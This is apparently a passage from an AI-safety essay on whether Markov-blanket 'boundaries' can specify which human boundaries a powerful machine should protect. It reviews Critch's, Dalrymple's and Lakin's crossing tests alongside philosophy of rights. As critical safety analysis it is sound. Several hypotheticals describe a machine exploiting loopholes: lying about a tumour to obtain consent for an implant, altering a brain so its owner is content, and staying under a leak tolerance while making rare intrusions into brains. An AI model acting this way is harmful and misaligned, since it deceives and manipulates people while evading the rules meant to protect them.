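Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues raise a more general doubt in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, which distinguishes two ideas that writers on active inference conflate. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a scientist's statistical model, like a line on a map. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They argue that the mathematics supports only the Pearl blanket, and that anyone who claims the boundary is real must add philosophical assumptions and defend them separately.

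The main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer and the leg kicks, though the patient could also have kicked on purpose. The hammer and a command from the patient's brain both act on the same spinal neurons, which move the leg. If the brain's command is the inside, its standard blanket includes the other direct causes of its effects, so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. Choosing the spinal neurons as the inside doesn't help, because the blanket then includes anyone else who might move the leg.

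Critch mostly escapes this example, because the calculation of infiltration doesn't include the other causes of a later effect. But two further objections from Bruineberg and colleagues apply fully to him. First, someone must choose which variable is internal before a blanket can be identified, and a different choice in the same diagram gives a different blanket. Second, the blanket depends on how finely the model describes the world. The hammer really strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and a still finer model would add more steps, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. As the model gets finer, the outermost thing that directly affects the inside moves further in.

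Where a model places a person's boundary would matter a great deal to a machine instructed to respect it. Suppose the machine alters the signals in someone's optic nerve. If the model puts the passive boundary at the retina, this counts as infiltration because the machine has bypassed the senses. If the boundary is instead where the nerve enters the brain, the machine has only changed what the person sees, and infiltration stays at zero.

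Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the accusation of confusing map and territory is itself a fallacy. They present Friston's theory as a consistent way to make inferences about systems that themselves make inferences, and see no contradiction in using it as a modelling tool. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence but concedes that a careless user could mistake part of the model for part of the world.

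This reply defends the scientists more than the boundary. A better reply is that an approximate boundary can be good enough for protection, as a line on a map can be. Two surveyors working separately will put a coastline in roughly the same place, though both must decide how to treat tides and small inlets. Critch hopes that human beings and an alien mind could agree on where a person ends. That would similarly require competent modellers who start with different variables to arrive at similar boundaries. Neither reply shows that they would, and until someone shows this, it would be unwise to let the machine choose the variables.

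### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers most of whom were at the AI company DeepMind, proposes an experimental method for identifying agents. It defines them as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if its customers cared more or less about price. A stone blocking a pipe is not, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

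Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the percentages swap, and a mouse that wants cheese switches to the left. It would also switch if the experimenter kept the cheese mostly on the right but made the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the side it didn't choose.

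In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The full method changes one variable at a time, holds the others fixed, and records what responds. It then classifies some variables as decisions and others as goals, and groups connected decisions and goals into agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, which no human does.

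Because the method relies on intervention, it shows the direction of influence, unlike mutual information. But it identifies decisions and goals, which don't locate a person's skin or the limits of their mind. It also fails badly in a case central to AI safety. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns about them by watching what the person does. The two share a goal, so the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A robot built to want whatever its owner wants would thus count as part of its owner, and it would be unclear how a rule against crossing the owner's boundary would apply to it.

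Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what the observer includes in it. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep doing the same thing if the heater began to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables, and how coarse they are, may affect whether the method finds an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the mouse example contains an agent only when the description has extra variables for the rules that govern the ice, the cheese and the mouse's choices, although the descriptions with and without them are essentially the same. The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure.

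To learn whether someone adapts, an experimenter has to repeatedly change what that person's actions achieve while keeping the rest of their life constant. A machine that did this to find people's boundaries would interfere with them on a large scale before it began to protect them.

### Searching unlabelled data

An algorithm for unsupervised agent discovery, released in December 2025, avoids experiments and works only from recordings. It receives a table of numbers that change over time, with no indication of which numbers belong together, and proceeds in five steps:

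1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Sort the rest into a chosen number of clusters, putting variables together if they share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test each cluster for a boundary. Given the cluster's present state, its next inner state and the next state of the environment should be independent, apart from a small permitted leak, ε.
4. If the clusters fail, reduce their number and go back to step 2.
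5. In each cluster that passes, classify the variables as sensory, active or internal. Everything else is environment.

The result can depend on ε, the size of the permitted leak. A leak of 0.052 bits a step, as in the previous section's coin example, would pass with ε at 0.1 bits and fail with ε at 0.01.

The developer tested the algorithm on simulated agents, simple controllers in a shared environment. When agents interacted or used the same resources, the algorithm soon merged them into one. The developer thinks this makes sense because the agents depended on each other. But it is a serious fault in a method for protecting people, because people interact all the time. Critch's definition could treat two friends as separate while they talk, since their words pass through mouths and ears. An algorithm that starts by grouping whatever is correlated may never test the split that separates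 them. If it treated a married couple as one agent, it would protect them from outsiders but not from each other.

The algorithm also merged agents that behave identically. Solar panels in different places, for example, respond to the sun in the same way, so the algorithm groups them into a single agent that passes the boundary test. It also tended to misclassify variables that seldom change, and the developer altered the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. Some of the variables that matter most in a human life, such as a religious faith or a promise kept for thirty years, might not change once during the recording.

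The largest obstacle is that the algorithm needs data from inside the agent, and nobody can record the inside of a person in enough detail. Indirect measurements would be less reliable. The developer takes some comfort in the fact that the systems of most interest are powerful AIs, whose internals may be open to inspection, but this doesn't help locate human beings. The developer also warns that the algorithm could put boundaries in the wrong places if the data omit a common cause, and says that it cannot yet find agents in real-world data. The main reason for optimism is that people learn to pick out agents from what they see and hear, so some efficient procedure must exist.

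### Boundaries that move

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that handles moving things by labelling each small element of a system as environment, boundary or inside, and letting the label change over time. An element must be part of the boundary before it can pass from the environment to the inside. An atom in a piece of bread could therefore begin as environment and end as part of the person who eats it.

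The algorithm models the environment, the boundary and the inside with a few hidden variables each. The environment's variables and the inside's variables can influence each other only through the boundary's variables. Each element is labelled as part of one of these three groups, and its behaviour depends only on that group's variables. The algorithm starts with a guess at the labels, estimates the hidden variables that would best explain the data, revises the labels to fit, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the result with the best score.

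One test was a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of balls and sends the one at the far end flying. An older method, with fixed boundaries, always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new method usually labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the still balls as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that were just colliding, so it was empty most of the time. The second most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. People naturally see the toy in both ways.

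The algorithm also followed a flame along a burning fuse, with one boundary in front and another behind, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, it picked out a membrane as it formed and a nucleus as it tightened. But when the membrane grew rotating arms, the algorithm assigned the membrane to a new object, and eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching between objects. Similar behavior would be troubling in a guardian of people, because a girl who grows up, or a man whose personality has changed after a stroke, should not lose protection by being treated as a new object.

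These results answer the grasshopper argument fairly well, but they make the choice of boundary harder. Every small element has a blanket at every moment, and there are far more blankets once they can move. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a principle from outside the theory of blankets and prefer the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. They don't claim that the resulting objects have any special metaphysical standing. A good label makes the world easier to predict, as "proton" does by implying a particular charge and mass.

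Choosing the simplest description is sensible in physics but risky when the goal is to protect people, because the simplest description may leave out individuals. The simplest way to describe commuters in a tunnel may be as a flow, and a population that a ruler has drilled to act in unison is easier to describe as one object than as a million. By this standard, a machine that made people more predictable could weaken the case for treating them as separate.

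In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested whether something that looks like an organism has a Markov blanket where its edge appears to be. He simulated two chemicals that react and spread, forming spots that feed, divide, compete and die. From one long run he took about 96,000 observations of single spots. For each, he measured the average concentration of one chemical in the core and in a ring just outside, then tested how much of the connection between core and ring was accounted for by the state of the edge.

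| What the observer knows about the edge | Remaining dependence between core and ring, bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| The flow of both chemicals across it | 0.19 |
| The concentration of both chemicals at it | 0.09 |

Knowing the flow made the dependence between the two sides 73% stronger. The flow depends on the difference between them, so someone who knows the flow can infer more about one side from the other. Knowing the concentration at the edge reduced the dependence by only 19%. A band of the surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius did separate the core from what lay beyond the band.

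Pearson's result shows that a visible edge and a statistical boundary can be in different places, and that a plausible choice of what to measure at the edge can make the separation look worse than measuring nothing there. It doesn't refute Critch, who compares one step with the next, because Pearson looked at core and ring at a single moment, as Friston's condition requires. It also doesn't rule out a thin blanket in a finer description of the spots, because he summed up core and ring with one number each.

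### Choosing which boundaries to protect

Even a perfect detector would find far too many boundaries. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) argues that nearly all sufficiently large systems have Markov blankets in a weakened, slightly leaky sense, perhaps including candle flames. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, treats a blanket's strength as a matter of degree, dependent on the observer and the scale of observation. He quotes a description of the universe as blankets within blankets, "all the way up, and all the way down". A person is made of cells and may belong to a family, a firm and a country. A theory of boundaries can reasonably recognise all of these, since biologists, doctors and employers need different ones, but a rule that forbids crossing boundaries has to specify which ones it covers.

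These boundaries can't all be protected equally, because they conflict. A surgeon destroys thousands of healthy cells to reach a tumour. Someone who leaves a strict religious community, or escapes across a closed border, breaks a group's boundary to take charge of their own life. Most people would side with the patient and the person who leaves, but the number of bits crossing each boundary doesn't explain the difference in moral weight. A well-guarded dictatorship, for example, might have a much tighter boundary than any of its citizens.

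Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, shows how a purpose can settle the choice between possible boundaries. He adapts Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to product design, where the statistically most natural surface may not be the one that makes a cup work. The algorithm searches for a boundary that fits the data and meets the designer's requirements, with a penalty for each requirement it fails. The requirements determine which boundary is chosen when several fit the data, and they alone determine it when the data carry no information.

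The same method could pick out people if someone wrote suitable requirements, such as "a system that can give or refuse consent". Others could then inspect that choice, which is better than hiding it in the selection of variables. But because data about the inside of a human being are so poor, the result would depend heavily on the requirements. Whoever wrote them would largely decide who counts, and a requirement about consent, for example, would exclude all newborn babies.

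Babies are also a problem for the definition. Before birth, a child receives oxygen, food and hormones through the umbilical cord, and very little of this passes through its senses. After birth it has working senses and can cry, but its survival depends much more on its parents' decisions than on its own, so it only partly satisfies Critch's requirement that a living system's decisions keep the system going. A new boundary does not obviously begin at any particular moment in the months before and after birth. Pearson's spots changed most at division and shortly before death, and he needed a rule for deciding when one spot had become two. His procedure merged touching regions whenever circles of the same area would overlap. This is reasonable for chemistry, but a similar rule for mother and child would settle the disputed question by convention.

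At the other end of life, a patient with advanced dementia may make few decisions that keep them alive, and a patient on a ventilator depends on a machine for every breath. Someone under general anaesthetic can sense and do almost nothing for a few hours. Any threshold for the strength of a boundary would therefore risk excluding people when they are least able to defend themselves. When Beck and Ramstead's flame went out, their algorithm correctly stopped reporting an object. But a guardian that saw a man's heart stop should call an ambulance, not conclude that there was no one left to protect.

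The natural remedy is to decide separately who is protected, and to use measurement only to locate each protected being's boundary. A specification could cover every living human being, however weak the measured boundary, and rank a person above both the cells inside them and the groups they belong to. Dalrymple's phrase "existing sentient beings" is one such choice. It would include babies and patients under anaesthetic if sentience means a capacity that can lie dormant, and it would probably include many animals. None of these detection methods is designed to determine whether a being is sentient.

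## What counts as a crossing

A rule against crossing a person's boundary needs a test for which acts count as crossings, even after the boundary has been located. Lakin, Dalrymple and Critch have each suggested one, and their tests give different results for ordinary events such as an operation, a meal and an infection.

### Leakage and piercing

The simplest test is Lakin's, in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. He measures piercing by infiltration, which is how much information gets past a person's senses. If very little does, nothing has pierced the membrane. The test does not depend on who sent the information, whether the person wanted it or whether it did any harm.

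Dalrymple proposed a test for piercing in a comment under the same post. He starts with an abstract model of the person in which the world affects them only through perception and they affect the world only through action. An act pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than it would have without the act. He judges the model's predictions against those of the best model that uses the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary directly.

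He gave the definition in words. As a formula, it is a difference of differences:

gap(x) = error of the bounded model if x happens − error of the best unrestricted model if x happens

piercing by act a = gap(a) − gap(baseline)

The subtraction in the first line removes unpredictability that has nothing to do with the boundary. If a man picks his lunch on a whim, both models predict his choice equally badly, so it leaves no gap between them. The subtraction in the second line removes whatever would have crossed the boundary anyway.

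Suppose the bounded model predicts, with 99% confidence, that a woman's hand will go up or down as she decides. A stranger grabs her wrist and moves the hand according to a coin toss. The model is now wrong half the time, and each mistake carries 6.6 bits of surprise, so its average error is about 3.3 bits. An unrestricted model that takes the coin into account makes no error. Without the stranger, the two models predict equally well, so the stranger's act pierces her boundary by 3.3 bits.

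Only 1 of those bits is infiltration, the information that the coin gives about where the hand will go. The other 2.3 bits arise because the bounded model assigns too high a probability to the hand obeying its owner. This second part lets the piercing test detect some predictable interference that infiltration misses. If the stranger ties the hand down instead, it never moves, so knowing about the rope adds nothing to a prediction based on how the hand now behaves, and infiltration is zero. But the bounded model still predicts that the hand will rise whenever its owner tries to raise it. If she tries half the time, the gap is again 3.3 bits.

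Tying down a hand adds to the gap only if nobody updates the model after the rope goes on. An observer who kept refitting the bounded model to the latest data would soon predict a motionless hand perfectly. The second part of the gap would vanish, and the piercing test would become the leakage test minus a baseline. Someone therefore has to fix the model in advance, and Dalrymple's verdicts often appeal to what is typical of human beings. A model of the typical person would fit some people badly. A man with a paralysed arm already departs from the model's predictions about that arm, so tying it down adds nothing to the gap. That result may be tolerable for the arm, but the same method could hide serious harm to anyone whose life the model already describes poorly.

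### The baseline

Whether an act counts as a crossing also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a patient is dying of an infection that a machine could cure. This morning the bounded model fitted the patient perfectly, so the gap was zero. The gap will be 2 bits a step if the infection goes untreated and 0.1 bits a step if the machine injects the cure. The injection therefore widens the gap compared with this morning but narrows it compared with leaving the infection untreated.

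| Baseline | Score for withholding the cure | Score for giving it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does nothing | 0 | −1.9 |
| The patient's condition this morning | +2 | +0.1 |
| The machine does the most helpful thing it can | +1.9 | 0 |

Dalrymple is sure that withholding a cure is not a piercing, because "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact." Another commenter asked whether he would still say so if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. If the baseline is inaction, he has to, because withholding the cure is itself inaction and so makes no difference relative to the baseline, however terrible the disease. The other two baselines also have problems. If the baseline is the patient's earlier condition, the machine is responsible for every illness it fails to prevent. If the baseline is the most helpful act, anyone who could have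 helped a stranger and didn't has pierced the stranger's boundary.

The philosopher Robert Nozick met the same difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he described a person's rights as a border and tried to say what someone who crosses it owes. If the victim's position was already getting worse, he asks, "is the baseline where he was heading or where he was then?" Nozick admits to leaving the question open, but a designer who wants a machine to apply the test has to answer it.

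Even "the machine does nothing" is an ambiguous baseline, because it can mean that the machine takes no further action or that it carries on as usual. If a machine has delivered a diabetic's insulin every morning for ten years, stopping pierces the diabetic's boundary only under the second reading. That reading seems better for a machine that people have come to depend on, though it would also make it hard for the machine to withdraw from anything.

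Comparing each act with what would otherwise have happened also means that one wrongdoer's presence can excuse another. Suppose one kidnapper is holding a man's arm, and a second would grab it if the first let go. Neither kidnapper makes a difference on his own, so under this test neither pierces the man's boundary. Dalrymple accepts a similar result for someone who is already a prisoner. The obvious fix is to judge the kidnappers together, against a baseline in which neither acts, but that requires a rule for deciding whose acts to group.

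A machine that only has to keep every score at or below zero may leave the patient alone. But if it tries to make the scores as low as possible, the negative score in the table gives it a reason to inject the cure, and the formula doesn't require it to ask first.

### The person's own decision rule

Critch's test takes into account the choice of the boundary's owner. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he imagines two paramecia, single-celled pond creatures, called Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up as well, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch's test therefore distinguishes violations from other crossings, which the other two tests do not.

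Critch's paramecium example, in which Alex supplies DNA to Bailey, fits awkwardly with his mathematics. A decision rule leaves out the environment, so Bailey's rule cannot predict which DNA Alex will supply. If Alex could be carrying any of four equally common variants, and the DNA goes straight to Bailey's inside, the rule's error at that step is at least 2 bits. "In accordance with the rule" therefore can't mean that the rule predicts everything that happens. It could mean that following the rule opens the boundary, or that the rule still describes Bailey well after the crossing. The paramecium example suggests the first reading. Critch's requirement that a rule fit over a stretch of time, and that the system's own choices not ruin that fit, suggests the second.

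Judging a crossing by whether the person admitted it can give a different result from judging it by whether the person's decision rule survives. A commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks whether euthanasia would always be a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. A patient who chooses to die admits the drug, but the patient's decision rule does not survive it. When a prison doctor force-feeds a hunger striker, the striker has not admitted the food, but the striker's decision rule survives. People who put autonomy first will judge both cases by admission, while those who put staying alive first will judge them by survival.

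The table applies the tests to six cases, with inaction as the baseline for piercing.

| Case | Leakage | Piercing | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stabbing | crossing | crossing | not admitted |
| Surgery with consent | crossing | crossing, during the operation | admitted, and survives |
| Withholding a cure | none | none | nothing to admit |
| Free food that someone accepts | crossing, in molecules | probably none | admitted, and survives |
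| A virus that a cell lets in | crossing | crossing, once it takes over | admitted, but does not survive |
| A nutrient that a cell takes in | crossing | none | admitted, and survives |

The tests give the same result for the stabbing. *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), another of Lakin's posts, lists three conditions for a piercing: a threat, a collision and an inadequate defence. For a sword to pierce a cat, there must be a sword, it must hit the cat, and the cat must fail to dodge or resist. A commenter asked what "threat" and "dangerous collision" mean in general, and Lakin replied that he was not immediately sure how to define them. A scalpel meets these conditions too, unless "threat" already means something that would wrong the victim.

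Under the piercing test, whether surgery counts as a crossing depends on how long the patient is observed. During the operation, an anaesthetised patient does almost nothing that a model of a perceiving, acting person would predict, so the gap between predicted and actual behaviour is large. Over ten years, if the tumour would have killed the patient, the operation makes the gap smaller. Over a long enough period, the surgery would therefore not count as a crossing, even if the patient had refused it, because the result doesn't depend on consent.

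The leakage test counts even free food as a crossing. The inside includes every molecule, so a free sandwich changes it in ways that partly depend on the sandwich, even if the person would have bought it anyway. Dalrymple thinks such a gift probably doesn't pierce the boundary, provided the food is within the range that people normally encounter and the person has the usual control over whether to accept it. Forcing someone to eat the sandwich would count as a crossing under both his test and Critch's.

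Withholding the cure does not count as a crossing under any of the tests. Under the leakage test, the infection counts as a crossing but is not attributed to anyone, and a patient whose request the machine refuses can still make decisions until the illness prevents it. If withholding a cure is wrong, it must be because of a separate duty to help.

### Viruses and nutrients

The virus and the nutrient are the hardest pair to separate without mentioning preferences, because the cell lets both of them in.

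Counting bits does not distinguish a virus from a molecule of sugar. A viral genome of 10,000 letters, each one of four, could carry up to 20,000 bits, far more than the sugar. But if only one strain is in circulation, an observer already knows the genome and learns only whether the virus arrived, which is at most 1 bit.

Once the virus is inside, infiltration may fall back almost to zero, because the virus's instructions are now part of the cell and the outside world has no further influence on it. The piercing test can still detect a problem, but only because its fixed model of a healthy cell mispredicts the infected one. A model refitted to the infected cell would accurately describe a cell that produces viruses, so the test would no longer detect the problem.

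A better test is whether the cell's decision rule survives. An observer could write down a rule that describes the healthy cell, then check how well it fits over the next day after sugar or a virus enters. Sugar helps keep the rule true, while the virus makes it false once the cell stops maintaining itself and copies the virus instead. In this ordinary case, the observer can tell the two apart without referring to what the cell prefers.

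Other cases are harder to classify. The chickenpox virus can lie dormant in nerve cells for decades, so someone who observed it only briefly would class it as harmless. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that another cell took in and kept. The bacteria permanently changed their host, so the rule that had described it no longer fit, yet the host's descendants include every animal. A test of survival cannot distinguish this kind of change from a harmful one. It would also class the change as harmful when a man stops drinking with the help of a drug, since the rule that described him as a drinker no longer fits. To say that he has improved, an observer has to rely on the man's own view or on someone else's idea of how he should live.

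In most cases, then, we can tell the virus from the nutrient without referring to preferences, by asking what keeps the cell working. The answer still depends on which rules count as describing a working cell and on how long we watch. Biologists would rarely disagree about those choices for a bacterium, but for a human being they are what people disagree about. Another commenter under Lakin's post conjectured more generally that almost any condition on a membrane that doesn't refer to what is inside will either let an adversary damage the inside or be so restrictive that it damages the being it protects. "Damage" here means a move towards a state that the being would disprefer. The conjecture rests on unsuitable conditions far outnumbering suitable ones, and nobody has proved it. Even if it is true, it would not rule out a carefully chosen exception.

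### Permission

People usually distinguish a surgeon from an attacker by asking whether the patient agreed. Dalrymple uses surgery as his main example of why he wants "boundary protocols", procedures by which people can let someone across. In his dialogue with Lakin, he imagines a patient who wants a surgeon to cut out a cancerous tumour. Without a protocol, the patient could not stop an overzealous guardian from keeping the blade away from their skin. He attributes the idea to Critch and thinks that, if it works, it would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries. But he did not see how to fill in the mathematics and hoped Critch would.

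Critch has described what a permission might look like. A householder normally stands between their home and the outside world. When they let in an electrician, they open that boundary for a purpose, and the agreed repairs become a boundary between the electrician and the rest of the householder's life. The electrician may affect that life by mending the wiring, but not by sneaking in to unplug the heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. An electrician who overhears a telephone conversation and makes a joke has also gone beyond the job, but Critch thinks the householder can laugh, and that small crossings that turn out to be harmless can even be comforting.

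This idea comes close to a formula. Let X be what the electrician chooses to do, R the agreed repairs and L the rest of the householder's life. The electrician stays within the scope if

I(L; X | R) ≈ 0,

which means that someone who knows what repairs took place learns almost nothing more about the householder's life from the electrician's choices. The repairs act as a Markov blanket.

The formula does not specify the purpose of the work, as Critch's next example shows. The electrician hacks a broken thermostat so that it sends emails to the householder's mother. If R is the physical state of everything electrical in the house, the emails pass the test, because they reach the mother only through the thermostat. They fail only if R means the repair that the householder wanted. Critch himself objects that the emails do not contribute to the purpose of the work. A machine that applied the formula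 would therefore need a description of that purpose, which it could get from an agreement but not from the flow of bits.

A complete protocol would also have to specify how long a permission lasts and how someone can withdraw it, since a patient under anaesthetic, for example, can't change their mind. It would also have to specify whether there are limits to what a person can permit. Nozick thinks a person can permit anything, unless they have an obligation to someone else: "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." Locke, whom he is discussing, held that nobody can authorise their own killing, because nobody has a right to commit suicide. A protocol for a powerful machine would have to adopt one of these views or a position between them, and the definition of a boundary doesn't help with that choice.

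Some people can't answer when asked for consent. A guardian that followed only a rule of prior consent would leave an unconscious accident victim to die. Nozick mentions a person who can be communicated with only after a brain operation. In such cases he would sometimes permit a crossing without consent, provided the person is compensated afterwards.

Permission is weakest as a safeguard when whoever asks for it can manipulate the answer. Suppose a machine wants to put an implant in a healthy man, so it tells him he has a tumour, and he agrees to an operation. His decision rule ran normally on false information and admitted the surgeon, so there is no violation under the admission form of Critch's test. The scope of his permission still excludes the implant, because he agreed only to the removal of a tumour. But scope wouldn't help if the machine had instead lied to make him want the implant.

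Another possible test is whether he would have agreed if he had known the truth. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, similarly defines soft paternalism as interference that someone would have consented to with better information, such as a push out of the way of a bus. The test seems right for the lie about the tumour, but it is harder to apply when someone must decide which truths matter. For example, a patient who saw a detailed film of an operation might refuse it, even if they would later have been glad to have had it.

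The virus raises the same problem in a simpler form, because it enters the cell by fitting a receptor that the cell uses for something else. A commenter on Lakin's *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) describes membranes as filters and points out that manipulation can lead an agent to set its filter to admit harmful things. The cell has only the receptor, with no better judgement for the virus to override. People can reconsider, but Critch's decision rule describes what they do, not what they would do after reflection. Protecting them from a manipulated "yes" requires either adding an account of reflection, which reintroduces preferences, or treating the lie as a crossing, which depends on how a theory of boundaries treats the senses.

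### Small effects

A guardian that enforced the leakage test literally would also have to forbid breathing and radio transmission, because one person's breath changes the air in another person's lungs and a transmitter very slightly warms everyone nearby. The question in the comment about euthanasia is how much of a toxin one person can give another before it counts as a violation, with examples ranging from the carbon dioxide in a breath to a little alcohol, and then to a lot. An organism also could not survive behind a perfectly fixed boundary. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that living things, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

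The usual answer is to ignore any leak below a tolerance of ε bits per step, but this still allows rare disasters. If ε is 0.01 bits, a machine could stay within this limit while having about a one in 3,300 chance, at each step, of putting a 20-bit message directly into someone's brain. Over a life of a million steps, that would allow about 300 such intrusions.

Nozick had looked for a tolerance of the same kind. He asked how small a risk of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, and considered counting an act as a violation if its expected harm to the person, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reached a specified value. He found that the natural-rights tradition could not use such a limit, because it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since the tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain, it has no obvious place to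 set one for harms that are only risked. He also noticed that people do not judge risks by size alone. A railway may put a passer-by in as much danger as a compulsory game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, yet a society may allow the railway and forbid the game because it thinks trains are worth the risk.

Philosophers have debated the same problem as an objection to self-ownership, the view that each person owns their body and others may not damage or use it without permission. Sobel imagines a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories that settles on people's skin and whose only effect is to make them itch once a year. Putting it on someone's skin without permission seems to infringe their ownership of that skin. If the right protects people just as strongly against small harms as against large ones, justifying one itch would take as much benefit to society as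 justifying the theft of a kidney. Since the pollutant lands on a great many people, the right would forbid much of the world's industry and transport.

Peter Railton went further in a 1985 paper. As Badhwar (2018) reports his argument in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, someone who sprays their lettuce with an insecticide that drifts next door and gives a neighbour a nervous disorder has wrongfully crossed a boundary, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Railton meant this as an objection to theories of natural rights. Under the leakage test, an unforeseeable effect can also count as a crossing, because the calculation takes no account of what anyone knew.

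Badhwar replies that an act violates someone's rights only if the person acting intended, foresaw or could have foreseen the result. If the wind blows a woman into a stranger's house, she has not invaded it. The stranger may still keep her out, just as people may protect themselves from tornadoes, which violate nobody's rights. This defence is reasonable for human beings, but it would excuse much less in a machine that could predict where the insecticide would drift, whose lungs it would reach and what it would do there. The better the machine's foresight, the closer its duty comes to the strict one that Railton thought absurd for people.

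Badhwar's other reply, which doesn't depend on foresight, is that rights to be free from interference exist to protect people's freedom to act, so everyone must be able to exercise them at once. If it is a violation to accidentally send a chip of stone a hundred yards and lightly flick a stranger's hand, then nobody can do anything without violating somebody's rights. She argues that a right no one may exercise isn't a right, so rights against interference must exclude harmless and unavoidable side effects from the start. She cites Eric Mack, who calls this "elbow room", and an English court that in 1862 accepted burning leaves and emptying cesspools as ordinary uses of land if people did them considerately. Mack adds that the same acts are wrong if someone does them out of malice.

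This is a better reason for ignoring a breath than the small number of bits it carries, and it suggests setting ε just high enough for everyone to live an ordinary life. But a machine can pursue its goals without breathing, and it might be able to route its radio signals around people, so people's need for elbow room does not obviously entitle it to the same allowance. Mack's point about malice is also hard to put into an information measure, since smoke from a bonfire lit out of spite may carry the same bits as smoke from one lit considerately.

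Critch's more recent paper, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), offers another way to leave out trivial cases. It defines stealing as a violation of someone's resource boundaries without their permission that "predictably destabilizes anticipations of control and possession." A stranger's breath would not count, because it upsets nobody's expectations about what they control. The definition applies to resources, but a similar condition could apply to bodies. Disturbingly, it also excludes stable predation and parasitism, because everyone involved can anticipate them, a consequence Critch partly accepts. If a machine took the same thing from everyone on the first of every month, people would eventually expect it, and the taking would no longer count as stealing.

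### Crossing and paying

If some unpermitted crossings are unavoidable and not all of them are trivial, one could allow them in exchange for compensation. Nozick considers a rule that lets people cross a border if they fully compensate the person whose border it is, leaving that person no worse off, in their own estimation, than if there had been no crossing. The rule works well for small effects, since polluters could pay a little into a fund for everyone on whom their smoke lands.

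Nozick would not let people cross every border on these terms. People fear some acts, such as assault, even when they are sure of full compensation. The rule also gives the person who crosses all the benefit of the exchange. If Anna would pay $100 to use Ben's garden and Ben would accept as little as $10, Anna can walk in, hand over $10 and keep the $90 gain they could have bargained over. And the rule treats people as means to others' ends. Sobel answers the objection about unfair division by requiring a larger payment. He thinks that Nozick has no good reason for limiting the rule this way, and that by accepting it at all Nozick has abandoned strict self-ownership. If anyone may cross a border for a fee, the border doesn't forbid crossing and only sets how well off its owner must remain.

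Compensation is an especially poor safeguard against a superior mind, because the amount due depends on the person's own estimate of whether they are worse off, and the crossing may change that estimate. If a machine altered a woman's brain so that she was content with the alteration, it would owe her nothing. Crossings that affect a person's judgement therefore require permission beforehand.

Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* (2013) argues that protection should vary with the seriousness of the infringement. A Mises Institute columnist quotes his proposal that justifying an infringement might require a social gain at least twenty times as large as the harm it causes. A critic objects that this would permit severe harm to a few people whenever the gain was large enough. The columnist answers that one can let gains outweigh trivial infringements but not grave ones. A guardian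 could do this by applying a sliding scale to minor crossings and prohibiting major ones outright. Someone would still have to decide where the prohibition starts and find a better measure of harm than bits.

*Trivial Rights Infringements*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes a driver whose exhaust leaves a few particles in a neighbour's lungs, and argues that such cases are a problem for other theories of rights as well as for libertarianism. Anyone who wants a firm line around a person has to explain why the particles don't cross it, or why crossing it is sometimes acceptable.

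Small effects also add up. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes violations, which the boundary survives, from dissolutions, which destroy a person's capacity to maintain it. Injecting someone with harmless saline against their will is a violation, while injecting them with deadly poison is a dissolution. Lakin thinks preventing dissolutions is more important. But a commenter asks about someone who is forced to have saline injections several times a day, or whose possessions disappear too often for them to accumulate any. Although no single act destroys the boundary, the person has lost control of what lies inside it.

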